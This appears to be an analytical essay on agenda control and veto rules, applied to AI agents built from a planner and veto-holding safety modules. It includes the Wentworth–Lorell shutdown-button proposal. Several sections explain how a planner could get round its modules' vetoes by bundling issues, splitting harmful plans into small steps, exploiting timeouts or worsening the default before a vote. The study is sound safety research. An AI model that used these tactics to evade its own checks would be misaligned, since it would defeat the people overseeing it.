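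The argument is right about how far a proposer can move the outcome, but that doesn't mean members share in the remaining gain. In every row of the table, the outcome is as far from each module's ideal point as the default was, so the planner takes the whole benefit of the change, whatever its size. In the first row, both modules would have preferred (1.5, 1.5) to (3, 3), but the planner has no reason to offer it.

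Adding a veto player can also increase change. Gehlbach and Malesky (2007), in *The Role of Veto Players in Economic Reform*, point out that the usual argument that more veto players mean less change assumes the same player keeps control of the agenda. Suppose a single decision-maker at 4 faces a default of 0. Acting alone, it moves the outcome to 4. If a veto player at 10 is added and given the sole right to make proposals, the outcome is 8, twice as much change. From a default of 7, the decision-maker alone would move the outcome down to 4, but with the new player the outcome stays at 7. An outcome of 8 would also stay in place, because it is inside the gridlock interval.

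Gehlbach and Malesky tested this on 24 countries in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, using an index of economic reform that averaged scores in eight areas, such as prices, trade and privatization. In countries still close to the socialist starting point, where most leaders agreed that something had to change, having more veto players was associated with more change in the index. After the first reforms, it was associated with less change. This pattern fits their theory and is hard to reconcile with the simpler view that more veto players always mean less change. The test is indirect, though, because it was often unclear who controlled the agenda in these countries.

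### Why asking repeatedly gains the proposer nothing

Under a unanimity rule, a proposer can't lead members with consistent preferences in stages to an outcome they would have rejected in one step. Suppose the proposer gets them to replace x with y, and then y with z. Every member must like y at least as much as x, and z at least as much as y, so every member likes z at least as much as x. This means z was in the overlap from the start, and the proposer could have offered it immediately. The same reasoning covers any number of steps. It fails under majority rule only because a different majority can support each step.

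Every accepted change therefore leaves the proposer with the same overlap or a smaller one, so a cautious proposer can do worse than a bold one. From a default of 0, the proposer could get 8 at once. If it first offers 4, the member whose ideal point is 4 will accept and then refuse everything else. If it first offers 2, it can get no further than 6.

So far, the members have compared each proposal only with the current default. If they instead look ahead to where a yes and a no will eventually lead, the result is the same, as it was with a single member. Suppose two votes remain and the default is x. If the members refuse the next proposal, the proposer will use the last vote to offer b, its favorite option in the overlap. The members will therefore accept the next proposal only if it leads to something they all like at least as much as b. Every member also likes any such option at least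 as much as x, so it is already in the overlap, and the proposer likes it no more than b.

This argument applies a more general theorem to unanimity. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) study a proposer that makes a fixed number of offers, choosing each after seeing the previous vote. The theorem covers any voting rule, as long as there are finitely many options and nobody is indifferent between any two of them. The outcome is the one the proposer would reach by repeatedly offering its favorite acceptable change, as if each vote were the last. If every member has a veto, this process ends after one change.

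### When the order of offers matters

The proof assumes that the proposer could have made its best offer at the start. If someone else controls which options appear, or some options become available only later, the order of proposals can decide the outcome.

When the pizza committee in *Why Subagents?* is limited to one topping, it keeps whichever it is offered first. Every member accepts either topping on a plain pizza, but once one is on, at least one member vetoes switching to the other.

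A member that foresees this may hold out. Suppose each member scores its own topping 10, the other topping 3 and plain cheese 0. The shop offers pepperoni today. Tomorrow it has a 50 percent chance of offering mushrooms, and then it closes. If the mushroom-lover accepts pepperoni, it gets 3 and no more, because the pepperoni-lover will veto a switch to mushrooms. If it refuses and the mushrooms arrive, the pepperoni-lover will accept them, since 3 is better than 0. Refusing is therefore worth 5 on average, so the mushroom-lover refuses, and half the time the two end up with plain pizza, which both like least. If the chance of mushrooms were below 30 percent, the mushroom-lover would accept pepperoni.

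In the original committee, each member wants its own topping and values the other's no more than plain cheese. A member therefore loses nothing by holding out, so even a tiny chance of a better offer justifies a veto. If both members reason this way and the shop closes without warning, they may never get a topping.

Holding out for mushroom works when the proposer is a shop that doesn't care which pizza it sells. But a proposer that prefers pepperoni will offer it again tomorrow, so the mushroom-lover gains nothing by refusing today and might as well accept.

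### Could the members make a deal?

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that members with vetoes have a reason to trade them away. They concede that the kind of committee Wentworth had earlier defended wastes opportunities.

| Pizza | John's score | David's score |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

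John and David receive a few random offers to swap their pizza for another, and either can veto a swap. John vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so they could gain by giving up these two vetoes together. They would sometimes get anchovy instead of mushroom, which is worse for John, and sometimes pepperoni instead of anchovy, which is worse for David, but on balance some mushroom pizzas would become pepperoni.

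Whether the deal is fair depends on how often each swap comes up. If there are many more chances to go from anchovy to pepperoni than from mushroom to anchovy, David gives up more than he gets. The essay's solution is a random contract. They choose odds that keep the expected number of anchovy pizzas the same as before, and a draw at signing decides whether each person's concession applies.

The essay does not give the odds, but they are easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose John and David start with cheese and get three offers, each equally likely to be any of the other four pizzas, which makes 64 equally likely sequences. The anchovy count stays the same if John always makes his concession and David's applies with probability two-thirds.

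| Final pizza | Sequences without a contract | Average with the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 37 | 37 |
| Pepperoni | 14 | 17 |
| Anchovy | 9 | 9 |
| Mushroom | 4 | 1 |

The contract changes three pizzas in 64 from mushroom to pepperoni, which both people prefer. If David's concession always applied, there would be 19 pepperoni pizzas and 7 anchovy, and most of the gain would go to John.

Wentworth and Lorell claim that any committee that prefers B to A, but won't trade either for C or C for either, can find a random contract that shifts some probability from A to B. Only committees whose choices already follow a single ranking have nothing left to gain from such contracts. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that members with vetoes will tend to make contracts that turn them into a single utility maximizer.

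They present this as an intuitive argument and list several weak points. The members in the example are short-sighted when they vote on swaps but far-sighted when they sign the contract. The authors think this makes sense if something else, such as a designer or a training process, sets the members' preferences in advance. Two members with different beliefs about which offers will come might not find odds that suit them both, although bets or insurance might solve this. The value of each pizza can also change as time runs out or news arrives, so the contract may have to fix a policy instead of a list of concessions.

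The gain is also harder to see for the agent as a whole. The contract changes some mushroom pizzas into anchovy in some sequences of offers and some anchovy pizzas into pepperoni in others, and the committee had no preference about either swap. No single sequence changes mushroom into pepperoni, so the improvement appears only in the odds over all possible sequences. An agent that has gaps in its preferences, but no John and David inside it, would want the contract only if it compared those odds.

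The essay matters for AI safety because the researcher Elliott Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that accept being shut down. If members will contract with each other to fill the gaps in those preferences, that design may not last.

The deal looks worse for a committee when a self-interested proposer chooses the offers than when they arrive at random, as in the essay. Suppose the proposer likes anchovy best and the current pizza is mushroom. John's concession would let the proposer switch to anchovy, and the proposer would never offer pepperoni afterward. John would give up a veto and get nothing in return, so he shouldn't sign.

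A different contract might help the other modules against a proposer. In the juice example, the safety and cost modules both preferred slow mopping to the quick mopping that the planner offered. Because one veto is enough, if either module could bind itself to refuse quick mopping, the planner would offer slow mopping, which it likes better than leaving the spill. The planner must believe the threat, though, and a contract that the modules cannot break is one way to convince it.

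### Packages

A package combines several issues into a single yes-or-no vote. Suppose a proposer and one member face two issues, and each measures gains and losses relative to the default.

| Proposal | Proposer | Member | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 alone | +5 | −3 | Fails |
| Issue 2 alone | +1 | +4 | Passes |
| Both together | +6 | +1 | Passes |

If the two issues get separate votes, the member vetoes issue 1, approves issue 2 and ends up with +4. If they come as a package, it can only choose between +1 and nothing, so it approves the package and accepts a 3-point loss on issue 1, which it would have vetoed in a separate vote.

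This works only if the proposer holds issue 2 back. Once issue 2 has passed by itself, it is part of the default and the member already has its 4 points. Adding issue 1 would then take the member from +4 to +1, so the member would refuse. A proposer that bundles must therefore be able to keep good proposals off the agenda until it can attach something to them.

The more small matters a proposer can add, the closer it can bring the member to zero. In this example, it could add a third issue that is worth something to the proposer and takes 1 point from the member. The member's veto stops the proposer from pushing the member below zero. Bundling is far more powerful without vetoes. Ali and colleagues show that if no voter holds a veto and the proposer can combine any decision with transfers of money, the proposer can get its favorite outcome, or something very close to it, given enough rounds.

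Tsebelis uses US presidents as an example of members who dislike packages. Congress writes the bills, and a president has to accept or veto each one whole. Presidents keep asking for a line-item veto, which would let them strike out parts of a bill, and Tsebelis takes this as a sign that they have less influence over legislation than Congress does.

Packages aren't always bad for members. Consider two issues and two members with vetoes.

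| Proposal | Proposer | Safety module | Cost module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | +5 | −3 | +3 |
| Issue 2 | +1 | +4 | −2 |
| Both together | +6 | +1 | +1 |

If the two issues are voted on separately, the safety module vetoes issue 1 and the cost module vetoes issue 2, so everyone is left with the default. A package combining them passes, and everyone gains. Requiring separate votes would protect the member in the earlier example but would block this deal, unless the modules could rely on each other to vote yes on both issues.

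Members can also link two issues by blocking one until they get the other. In September 1988, Republican senators filibustered an increase in the minimum wage. According to *Revolving Gridlock*, they opposed the increase, but some also saw a chance to get action on the last 25 of President Reagan's nominees for federal judgeships. A module that only compares each proposal with the default can't do this, because it approves any proposal that isn't worse than the default.

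### Splitting a harmful plan

A proposer might also do the reverse and cut a harmful plan into pieces that look harmless. The proof about repeated offers shows that if a member likes the final result less than the starting point, at least one step must make that member worse off, however finely the plan is cut. A member that scores every step accurately and refuses any loss will veto that step, so the tactic fails.

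Splitting can work when a member falls short of this standard, commonly by tolerating small losses. Suppose the safety module ignores any loss smaller than 1 point, perhaps because its scores are noisy. It would veto a plan that lowers its score by 3 points, but it would allow six steps that each lower it by 0.5. If it compared each step with the original default instead of the latest one, it would veto the second step, when the total loss reached 1.

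Another is to judge each action separately rather than the situation it leads to. A household robot's planner might propose switching off the kitchen fan to save power, and later propose cleaning the oven with a solvent. The first is harmless when nobody is using chemicals, and the second is harmless when the fan is on. A check on each action separately would approve both, though no competent check would approve them together.

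Splitting also works if each piece goes only to the module that seems to be responsible for it. The cost module might approve the fan without the safety module ever checking it. Each member then has a veto over only some of the steps. A piece can also leave things in a state where stopping is worse than finishing, as when a robot has half dismantled a dishwasher. A member that foresees this will count it against the first piece, while one that doesn't will later face a worse default if it uses its veto.

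The proposer's best tactic therefore depends on how well the members judge. If they score everything accurately, it should bundle, because separate votes let them approve the parts they like and reject the rest. If they overlook small losses or interactions between steps, it should split the plans whose drawbacks they would miss in separate votes and bundle the others.

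## What can a proposer do when members can be outvoted?

Under a quota rule, a proposal needs only a fixed number of votes, such as five out of nine. Each proposal in a series can have different supporters, and the members who lose a vote are bound by the result. A proposer can therefore lead members in stages to an outcome they would have refused in one step. This can't happen when members hold vetoes, because the same members have to approve every step.

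### Leading short-sighted voters in circles

In this invented example, three members choose two settings of a machine, and any two votes can pass a change. Each member prefers settings closer to its ideal, which is (0, 0) for A, (6, 0) for B and (0, 6) for C. The machine starts at (2, 2). A proposer puts four changes to a vote, one after another, and the members compare each change only with the settings in place at the time.

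| Settings | A's distance | B's distance | C's distance | Votes in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), the start | 2.83 | 4.47 | 4.47 | |
| (3.9, 3.9) | 5.52 | 4.43 | 4.43 | B and C |
| (3.9, −3.8) | 5.45 | 4.34 | 10.55 | A and B |
| (9.7, 2.1) | 9.92 | 4.25 | 10.45 | B and C |
| (−9.6, 2.1) | 9.83 | 15.74 | 10.36 | A and C |

In every vote, two members gain a little and the third loses a lot. After four votes, all three are more than twice as far from their ideals as at the start. They would all vote to go back to (2, 2), but the proposer doesn't offer it.

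To find each step, the proposer reflects the current settings across the straight line through two members' ideal points. The reflected point is exactly as far from each of those ideal points as the current settings are, so both members will vote for a point slightly nearer the line than the reflected one. By choosing the right line each time, the proposer can keep moving the settings outward indefinitely.

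In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, McKelvey (1976) showed that a proposer can use majority cycles in this way to get almost any outcome from short-sighted voters. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) extended the result to any continuous preferences, as long as no two voters' preferences coincide in some region. A chain of majority votes then connects almost any two options. McKelvey points out that the chain can even end at an option that is worse for everybody than some alternative, as in the table.

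*Agenda manipulation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that the theorem doesn't apply when the options lie on a single scale and preferences are single-peaked. In that case, the median voter's favorite wins. The essay also expresses doubt that anyone could rig a real committee this easily, because people's preferences are rarely so simple and predictable, and suggests that the ideas may apply better to preferences that come from machines.

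Reaching a distant option can take many votes. Feld, Grofman and Miller's *Limits on Agenda Control* measures the proposer's reach with the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every line dividing the voters' ideal points evenly. In the example, the yolk is the circle that fits inside the triangle formed by the three ideal points, with a radius of about 1.76. A majority always refuses a proposal that is farther from the circle's center than the current option by more than twice the radius, so each vote can move the settings outward by at most about 3.5 units. Moving outward is much harder than moving toward the center, and it takes many more votes when the circle is small.

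Feld and Grofman's (1990) *Voting in One's Head as a Source of Nearly Transitive Individual Preferences* models a person as several perspectives that each have their own ideal point and choose between options by majority vote. Such a person can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, though only among options that are roughly equally good. The paper doesn't include a proposer, but if one perspective decided which options came up for comparison, McKelvey's result would suggest that it could exploit these cycles.

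### Voters who look ahead

Members that think about later votes are harder to lead. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023), the journal version of their 2022 paper on repeated offers, gives an example with four policies, three voters and a proposer that doesn't vote. A proposal needs two votes to pass, and the default is z.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
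|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | w | x | y | z |
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

When voters are short-sighted, the proposer gets its favorite policy, w, even though every voter prefers z to w. It offers y, then x, then w. Voters 2 and 3 prefer y to z, voters 1 and 2 prefer x to y, and voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so all three proposals pass.

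Now suppose the proposer announces the same list in advance and the voters work out where each vote leads. The last proposal, w, can win only if x is the default by then, so passing x in the second vote means ending up with w. A majority prefers both y and z to w, so the voters reject x and keep whichever of the two is the default. The first vote is therefore a choice between y and z, and y wins.

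A better list is x followed by y. If the voters refuse x, the next vote is between y and z, and y wins. The first vote is therefore effectively between x and y, and voters 1 and 2 pass x. No list of this kind gets w passed.

*Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (Shepsle and Weingast 1981), a conference paper published as a journal article in 1984, explains why. Its central idea is covering. Policy A beats policy B if a majority prefers A to B. A covers B if A beats B and every policy that beats A also beats B. A proposer bound to a fixed list of proposals can get only policies that the default doesn't cover.

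In the example, z covers w, because everyone prefers z to w, and the only policy that beats z, which is y, also beats w. But z doesn't cover x, because y beats z and loses to x. Equivalently, a list can take foresighted voters at most two majority steps from the default. From z, one step leads to y and a second to x, but w is a third step away. *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control* (Banks, 1985) works out exactly which policies can win under this procedure.

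Ordeshook and Schwartz (1987), in *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, objected that these limits hold only for "amendment agendas", where the winner of each vote faces the next proposal. Committees, including those in Congress, often use other kinds. A proposer has more influence when all the agendas that parliamentary practice allows are available, even over voters who look ahead.

One such agenda, which Ali and colleagues discuss, ends the process as soon as a proposal passes. The proposer announces w, x and y, in that order. If the voters refuse w and x, y beats z. Voters 1 and 2 would therefore pass x, because refusing it means getting y. Voters 1 and 3 pass w in the first vote, because refusing it means getting x. Reversing the order and making approval final gives the proposer its favorite policy, even though the voters foresee how each later vote would go.

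### Choosing each proposal after the last vote

A planner module usually sees how one vote went before deciding what to propose next, rather than being bound to a list. Ali and colleagues call this real-time agenda control. It could help the proposer, because the proposer can adapt to what has happened, or hurt it, because the proposer can't commit to a later proposal that it won't want to make when the time comes.

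With three rounds and an initial default of z, the example can be solved from the end backward.

In round 3, the proposer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so it picks its favorite among the policies that beat the default. It offers y if the default is z, x if the default is y, and w if the default is x.

Suppose the default is still z in round 2. If the voters refuse the proposal, the last round ends in y. The proposer offers y, because if y is the default in the last round, the outcome is x. Voters 1 and 2 prefer x to y, so they pass the proposal. If the default is already y in round 2, the proposer offers x. Passing it leads to w and refusing it leads to x, so voters 1 and 3 pass it to get w.

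If the voters reject the proposal in round 1, z stays the default with two rounds to go, which leads to x. The proposer offers y, which leads to w if accepted. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so the proposal passes.

| Round | Default | Proposal | Final outcome if it passes | Final outcome if it fails | Votes in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z | y | w | x | 1 and 3 |
| 2 | y | x | w | x | 1 and 3 |
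| 3 | x | w | w | x | 1 and 3 |

The same proposals that worked on short-sighted voters produce the same result with voters who look ahead. Only the votes differ, with voters 1 and 3 now supporting every proposal and voter 2 outvoted each time. A proposer can therefore use this sequence without knowing whether the voters look ahead. Ali and colleagues leave open what happens when voters look only part of the way ahead, or when only some of them look ahead.

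All three voters prefer the starting point, z, to the final outcome, w. Voters 1 and 3 could together block every proposal, and both would be better off if they did. But if z were still the default in the last round, the proposer would offer y, and voter 3, who likes y best, would join voter 2 in passing it. Voter 1 likes y least, so it would vote in round 2 for a proposal that leads to x. Voter 3 likes x least, so it votes in round 1 for a proposal that leads to w.

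The proposer could even offer w immediately. Everyone prefers the default to w, but w would pass by two votes to one because refusing it leads to x. If voters 1 and 3 could bind themselves to refuse everything, z would survive. Ali and colleagues mention voting blocs as a possible defense but don't analyze them.

If any one of the voters had held a veto, w would not have been chosen, because all three rank it below z. The same backward reasoning shows what happens if a proposal needs two votes, including one particular voter's.

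| Voter with a veto | Changes that pass | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | z to y, y to x, x to w | w |
| Voter 1 | None | z |
| Voter 2 | z to y, y to x | x |
| Voter 3 | z to y | y |

In this example, a voter who holds the only veto gets its favorite policy, though this isn't true in general. The veto protects only its holder. When voter 3 has it, voter 1 ends up with y, its worst option.

### Which problems are manipulable

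Ali and colleagues call a problem manipulable if, for every policy except the proposer's favorite, there is another policy that both the proposer and a majority strictly prefer. Suppose there are finitely many policies, nobody is indifferent between any two, and there are at least as many rounds as policies minus one. Then the proposer gets its favorite policy from every default if and only if the problem is manipulable.

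The example has four policies, so three rounds are enough for the proposer to reach its favorite. Each extra round lets it make one more improvement, and in a manipulable problem it can keep improving until it gets there. When there are infinitely many options, as with settings on a dial, the proposer can get as close to its favorite as it likes, given enough rounds.

A small change to the voters' preferences stops the proposer from manipulating the outcome in this example. Suppose a majority now prefers x to both w and z, and prefers w to y, while the other comparisons stay the same. If z is still the default in the last round, the proposer will offer x and it will pass. In earlier rounds, the voters refuse anything that would lead to w, because they expect x and prefer it. The proposer therefore can't get anything better than x, however many rounds there are.

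A proposer that had to follow a list of proposals announced in advance would do better here. It could list w first and y second, and the voters would pass w to avoid y. Without the list, the threat of y would not be credible, because a proposer that lost the vote on w would offer x instead.

How often a problem is manipulable depends on how many dimensions the options differ in. With one dimension, the gridlock interval under majority rule runs from the median voter's ideal point to the proposer's. With two, such as a robot's speed and its use of hot water, the proposer can't always get its way if its ideal point lies outside the area that the voters' ideal points enclose. With three or more, and preferences that depend on distance from an ideal point, almost every problem is manipulable under simple majority rule. The exceptions require a coincidence, such as four ideal points lying exactly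 in one plane.

When options vary along three or more dimensions, a proposer can almost always find a move toward its own ideal that a majority supports. From any current option other than that ideal, a small sideways move, at right angles to the direction of the ideal, leaves the proposer almost as well off. These sideways moves form a plane, and the voters almost always disagree about the best point in it, so a majority supports some sideways move. The proposer can then tilt that move slightly toward its ideal, which more than makes up for its small loss and still leaves the majority better off. With only two dimensions, the sideways moves lie along a line, and the median voter on that line may prefer the current option.

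Even if the voters' ideal points are close together, with the default among them and the proposer's ideal point far away, a proposer with enough rounds gets its ideal point. If it had to announce a list in advance, it could move the outcome only a short distance from the default. A proposer facing a decision with one or two dimensions therefore has a reason to add another, even if the default already matches its ideal on the new dimension.

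Manipulability also explains why a proposer that can add transfers to its proposals is so powerful when nobody holds a veto. If some member still has something to lose, the proposer can take part of it and divide it among itself and the remaining members. Everyone gains except the member who loses the transfer, and that member can't stop the change alone. If nobody has anything left to lose and the proposer still doesn't have its favorite outcome, the current outcome wastes something that a new proposal can use to benefit everybody.

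For problems with transfers, Ali and colleagues also give a limit on the number of rounds the proposer needs. With n members and a quota of q votes, it is n/(n − q), rounded up. The difference n − q is the number of members whose votes the proposer can do without. For nine members, the limits are:

| Votes needed | Members the proposer can do without | Rounds that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 3 |
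| 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 |
| 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 9 | 0 | No number |

Suppose the nine members have 10 points each and eight votes are needed. In the last round, the proposer takes member 1's points, and the other eight lose nothing by approving. One round earlier, everyone knows that member 1 will lose its points even if they refuse the current offer. The proposer makes an offer that will end with members 1 and 2 both at zero, which leaves only member 2 worse off than refusing would. Each additional round lets the proposer take one more member's points, so with nine rounds it takes all 90.

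The members who approve in this example are often indifferent, so it matters how they break ties. The theorem requires each member to break a tie between the same two final outcomes the same way every time. Suppose three voters hold 50, 30 and 20 cents of a dollar. If they break ties in the proposer's favor in the last two rounds but against the proposer before then, the proposer gets only 80 cents, and the voter with 20 cents keeps them. Adding rounds doesn't change this.

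When all nine votes are needed, the formula divides by zero and the theorem no longer applies, because every member has a veto.

### Deadlines and endless reconsideration

All of these results assume that voting stops after a known number of rounds. Without a deadline, the proposer can be much weaker. Ali and colleagues rework the four-policy example under a rule from *Bargaining over an endogenous agenda* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2014). Under this rule, bargaining ends only when the proposer tries to change the default and fails, or stops trying.

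| Default | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds | No deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | y | x | w | y |
| y | x | w | w | y |
| x | w | w | w | w |
| w | w | w | w | w |

Without a deadline, x can't last, because the proposer would immediately propose replacing it with w and a majority would agree. If the default is y, voters know that accepting x means ending up with w, so the majority that prefers y to w rejects x. With only one round, the same voters would accept x because it would be final. A deadline therefore lets the proposer commit to an offer.

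When the number of rounds is fixed, adding rounds never hurts the proposer. Having no limit is never better for the proposer than having a single round, so it has reason to create a deadline if there isn't one, for instance by manufacturing a crisis. An uncertain deadline also helps the proposer if everyone learns the date early enough. When the problem allows transfers and a simple majority decides, three rounds' notice is enough.

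*Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration* (Diermeier and Fong 2010; journal version 2011) shows how voters can protect each other when the proposer is very likely to get another chance to propose. Three players divide 10 dollars in whole dollars, and by default they get 3, 3 and 4. The first player makes all the proposals and also votes. If there is only one vote, the first player proposes 7, 3 and 0, and the second player, who still gets 3, accepts.

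If the proposer can come back with a new proposal, the second player refuses that offer. Once the default gives the third player nothing, the proposer can offer 10, 0 and 0, and the third player loses nothing by agreeing. The second player therefore has to protect the third player's share to protect its own. The outcome is 4, 3 and 3, even though no player in the model cares about fairness.

For the same reason, letting the proposer reconsider can make the whole group better off. In another example, five players each have a project that is worth more than it costs the group. A proposer that can make only one offer funds three projects, its own and the two cheapest others, while one that can reconsider funds four.

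Anesi and Seidmann's model describes committees that stop when members have nothing more to discuss, without a final vote. The European Union's Council of Ministers makes more than 80 percent of its decisions that way. The policies that can last in such a committee form what the paper calls a weakly stable set. No winning group that includes a proposer strictly prefers one policy in the set to another. For every policy outside the set, some such group likes a policy in the set at least as much.

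In the four-policy example, this set contains w and y. Anesi and Seidmann show that a higher quota can make fewer policies immovable, even though it makes changes harder to pass. A policy lasts partly because of the changes that voters expect to follow if they give it up, so a higher quota can stop it from lasting.

Reconsideration protects voters only if an approved policy can be reopened. If the group carries out a proposal as soon as it passes, the second player in the 10-dollar example can safely accept a split of 7, 3 and 0. According to Ali and colleagues, Duggan and Ma find that a lone proposer has close to dictatorial power when acceptance is final.

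The results also require a single proposer. In models of spending bills where several members take turns, as Ali and colleagues note, the power goes to whoever proposes last. The proposer and the voters must also know every voter's ranking. *Agendas, Strategic Voting, and Signaling with Incomplete Information* (1988) finds that when preferences are private, a policy that would beat every alternative in a head-to-head vote can lose, even if nearly everyone on the committee likes it best. The rule that a list can move foresighted voters at most two steps can also fail.

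### Dropping one veto from a composite agent

The designer of a composite agent might reasonably replace unanimity with "all but one" so that a single faulty or overcautious module can't block every action. But the change removes every module's veto, because no single module's vote is necessary any longer. Ali and colleagues write about legislatures, so the harm this does to an agent is an inference from their theorems.

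Letting members be outvoted does the least harm when the modules disagree along one scale. Suppose nine modules have ideal speeds of 1 through 9, the planner wants 10, and the default is 0. Under unanimity, the module at 1 limits the planner to a speed of 2. If eight votes are enough, the planner can ignore that module, and the module at 2 limits it to 4. More rounds of proposals wouldn't raise the speed further, because only the five modules with ideals above 4 would vote to go faster. Under simple majority rule, the planner would get 10.

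The loss is much larger if the planner can shift something the modules value, such as processing time. Nine modules with 10 units each could then lose all their units within nine rounds, as in the example with points. If the modules are short-sighted, the planner can simply take one module's share per round. The other eight compare the proposal with the current default, find nothing to object to and approve.

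Modules also tend to specialize, which makes each one easier to outvote. If only the safety module scores the risk of injury, a proposal that raises this risk and affects nothing else loses only that module's vote. The planner can pass it without a clever agenda, then do the same to the privacy module and then the cost module. Each round makes at most one module worse off, but after nine rounds all of them may be worse off than under the original default.

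The theory covers less between these cases. The result about three or more dimensions is proved for simple majority rule, so it doesn't show that a planner that needs eight votes out of nine can get the outcome it wants on speed, water and noise. For such an agent, a designer would have to check whether there is always a change that the planner and eight modules all prefer.

Letting modules reopen old decisions offers the protection that Diermeier and Fong describe only if the modules look ahead. In the 10-dollar example, a module that compares each proposal only with the current default would accept 7, 3 and 0, since its own share stays at 3. The proposer would then offer 10, 0 and 0, and the module that already had nothing would approve.

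## What if the proposer can affect what follows a refusal?

A veto protects a member only against outcomes worse than the default. In the earlier example with the member at 4 and the proposer at 10, a default of 2 leads to an outcome of 6. If the proposer can push the default down to −2 before making its offer, the outcome is 10, its own ideal point.

The member started 2 units from its ideal point of 4 and ended up 6 units away. It would have refused a direct move from 2 to either 10 or −2. But the only vote was between 10 and −2, which are equally far from 4, so the member did not approve anything worse than the alternative.

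### Ways to move a default

The proposer can make refusal worse by taking steps that need no approval. In the juice example, the planner needs a vote to mop, but perhaps not to drive around the house. If it rolls through the puddle on its way to fetch the mop, a refusal will leave a sticky trail across the whole ground floor. Suppose both modules now score the default −2 instead of 0, and all other scores stay the same. The cost module used to veto mopping the whole ground floor, which it scores −2. It now accepts, since refusing would also score −2, and the planner gets 6 points instead of the 5 it got from mopping the kitchen quickly.

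The proposer can also wait. Neither module can veto this, because waiting isn't a proposal. If the juice soaks into the floorboards overnight, both modules might score the default −3 by morning. Both would then accept the solvent, the planner's preferred option. *Veto Institutions, Hostage-taking, and Tacit Cooperation* (Fox and Polborn, 2022) describes a similar tactic in governments where one party controls the legislature and the other holds the veto. The legislature can use a project that benefits both parties as leverage to get a lopsided share of the projects that benefit only one.

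Timeouts can also help the proposer. If an agent carries out every plan that nobody refuses within ten seconds, a module that needs a minute to simulate a plan effectively has no veto. A planner that chooses which routine runs when the modules fail to agree can pick one with an outcome of −2 and then propose 10.

Finally, an approved action becomes the starting point for the next vote. The proposer described by Ali and colleagues exploits this when members can be outvoted, but gains nothing from it when they all hold vetoes and nothing else changes. Approvals can have lasting effects, though. *Bureaucrats, voters, and public investment* (Barseghyan and Coate, 2014) extends the Romer–Rosenthal model to a public good that lasts from one period to the next. In one equilibrium, the bureaucrat always proposes the most investment the voter will support. The level of the good then settles, or nearly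 settles, in some cases into a cycle between two levels.

### A shutdown button and the choice of default

Choosing the default can be hard even if nobody tampers with it. John Wentworth and David Lorell ran into this problem in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, which describes a design for an AI system that people can switch off.

The system should shut down when someone presses a button, shouldn't try to influence whether anyone presses it, and should give any agents it creates the same properties. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had struggled to meet all these requirements at once, even in a toy problem. In Wentworth and Lorell's version, which is almost the same, the agent acts, someone either presses the button or doesn't, and the agent acts again. They assume the designers already have one utility function for the agent's ordinary work and another that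 rewards shutting down.

Each utility function belongs to a subagent. If either subagent vetoes an action, the agent takes a default action instead. Both plan as though nothing anyone does can affect whether the button is pressed, but the working subagent assumes it won't be and the shutdown subagent assumes it will. The two can negotiate and make binding contracts.

Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that the subagents will bet all their influence on the button. The working subagent promises to follow the shutdown subagent's preferences if someone presses the button, and the shutdown subagent promises to follow the working subagent's preferences if no one does. Each thinks it has given away nothing. In the first step, the agent can take only actions that both subagents like at least as much as the default. It presumably won't build a helper that resists shutdown, because the shutdown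 subagent would veto that. Since neither subagent thinks anything can affect the button, neither should try to manipulate it, although they are least confident of this claim.

The obvious default is to do nothing, which is unlikely to be very bad. But if the shutdown subagent prefers doing nothing to every other action, it will veto them all and the agent will never do any work. The shutdown subagent must therefore assign higher utility to some available action than to doing nothing.

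One commenter asked whether designers could add an extra action that does nothing and gives the shutdown subagent 1 point of reward. In setter-model terms, this would put the default 1 point below that subagent's favorite option. The subagent could then accept a loss of up to 1 point in the first step in exchange for the reward in the second, and the size of the reward would determine the largest loss it would accept. Another commenter thought that choosing the default was almost certainly as hard as the original problem.

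Even a good default doesn't settle what the agent will do. Wentworth and Lorell note that giving every subagent a veto "still leaves a lot of degrees of freedom" in how far the agent pursues each one's goals. They would probably give the working subagent most of the bargaining power, so that people could see what the system does when it mostly pursues that subagent's goals. They don't specify a bargaining procedure, but if the working subagent made all the offers, this would be the setter model, and the shutdown subagent could end up with little more than the default gives it.

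### Objections to the shutdown proposal

One commenter didn't see how designers could allocate bargaining power when every subagent has a veto, since any subagent could demand an equal share and threaten to veto everything otherwise. The commenter suggested vetoes that work only some of the time, but expected them to break other parts of the proposal. The setter model avoids this problem by assuming that a member accepts anything at least as good as the default.

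Another objection was that the shutdown subagent might veto investments. Suppose the agent can give up 1 point now to gain 10 points in every later step. The shutdown subagent is sure that the agent is about to shut down, so it might count only the immediate loss. The reply was that the two subagents have different utility functions, so an action that lowers the working subagent's utility by 1 point might not lower the shutdown subagent's at all.

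The same commenter objected that each subagent has to be badly mistaken about the chance of shutdown, and the reply agreed. These mistakes could cost the agent money, because it would bet that the button's state doesn't depend on whether a person presses it. One suggested fix was to add a third subagent that has accurate beliefs and cares only about winning bets inside the agent. Nobody had a good argument about whether this would give the agent a reason to influence the button.

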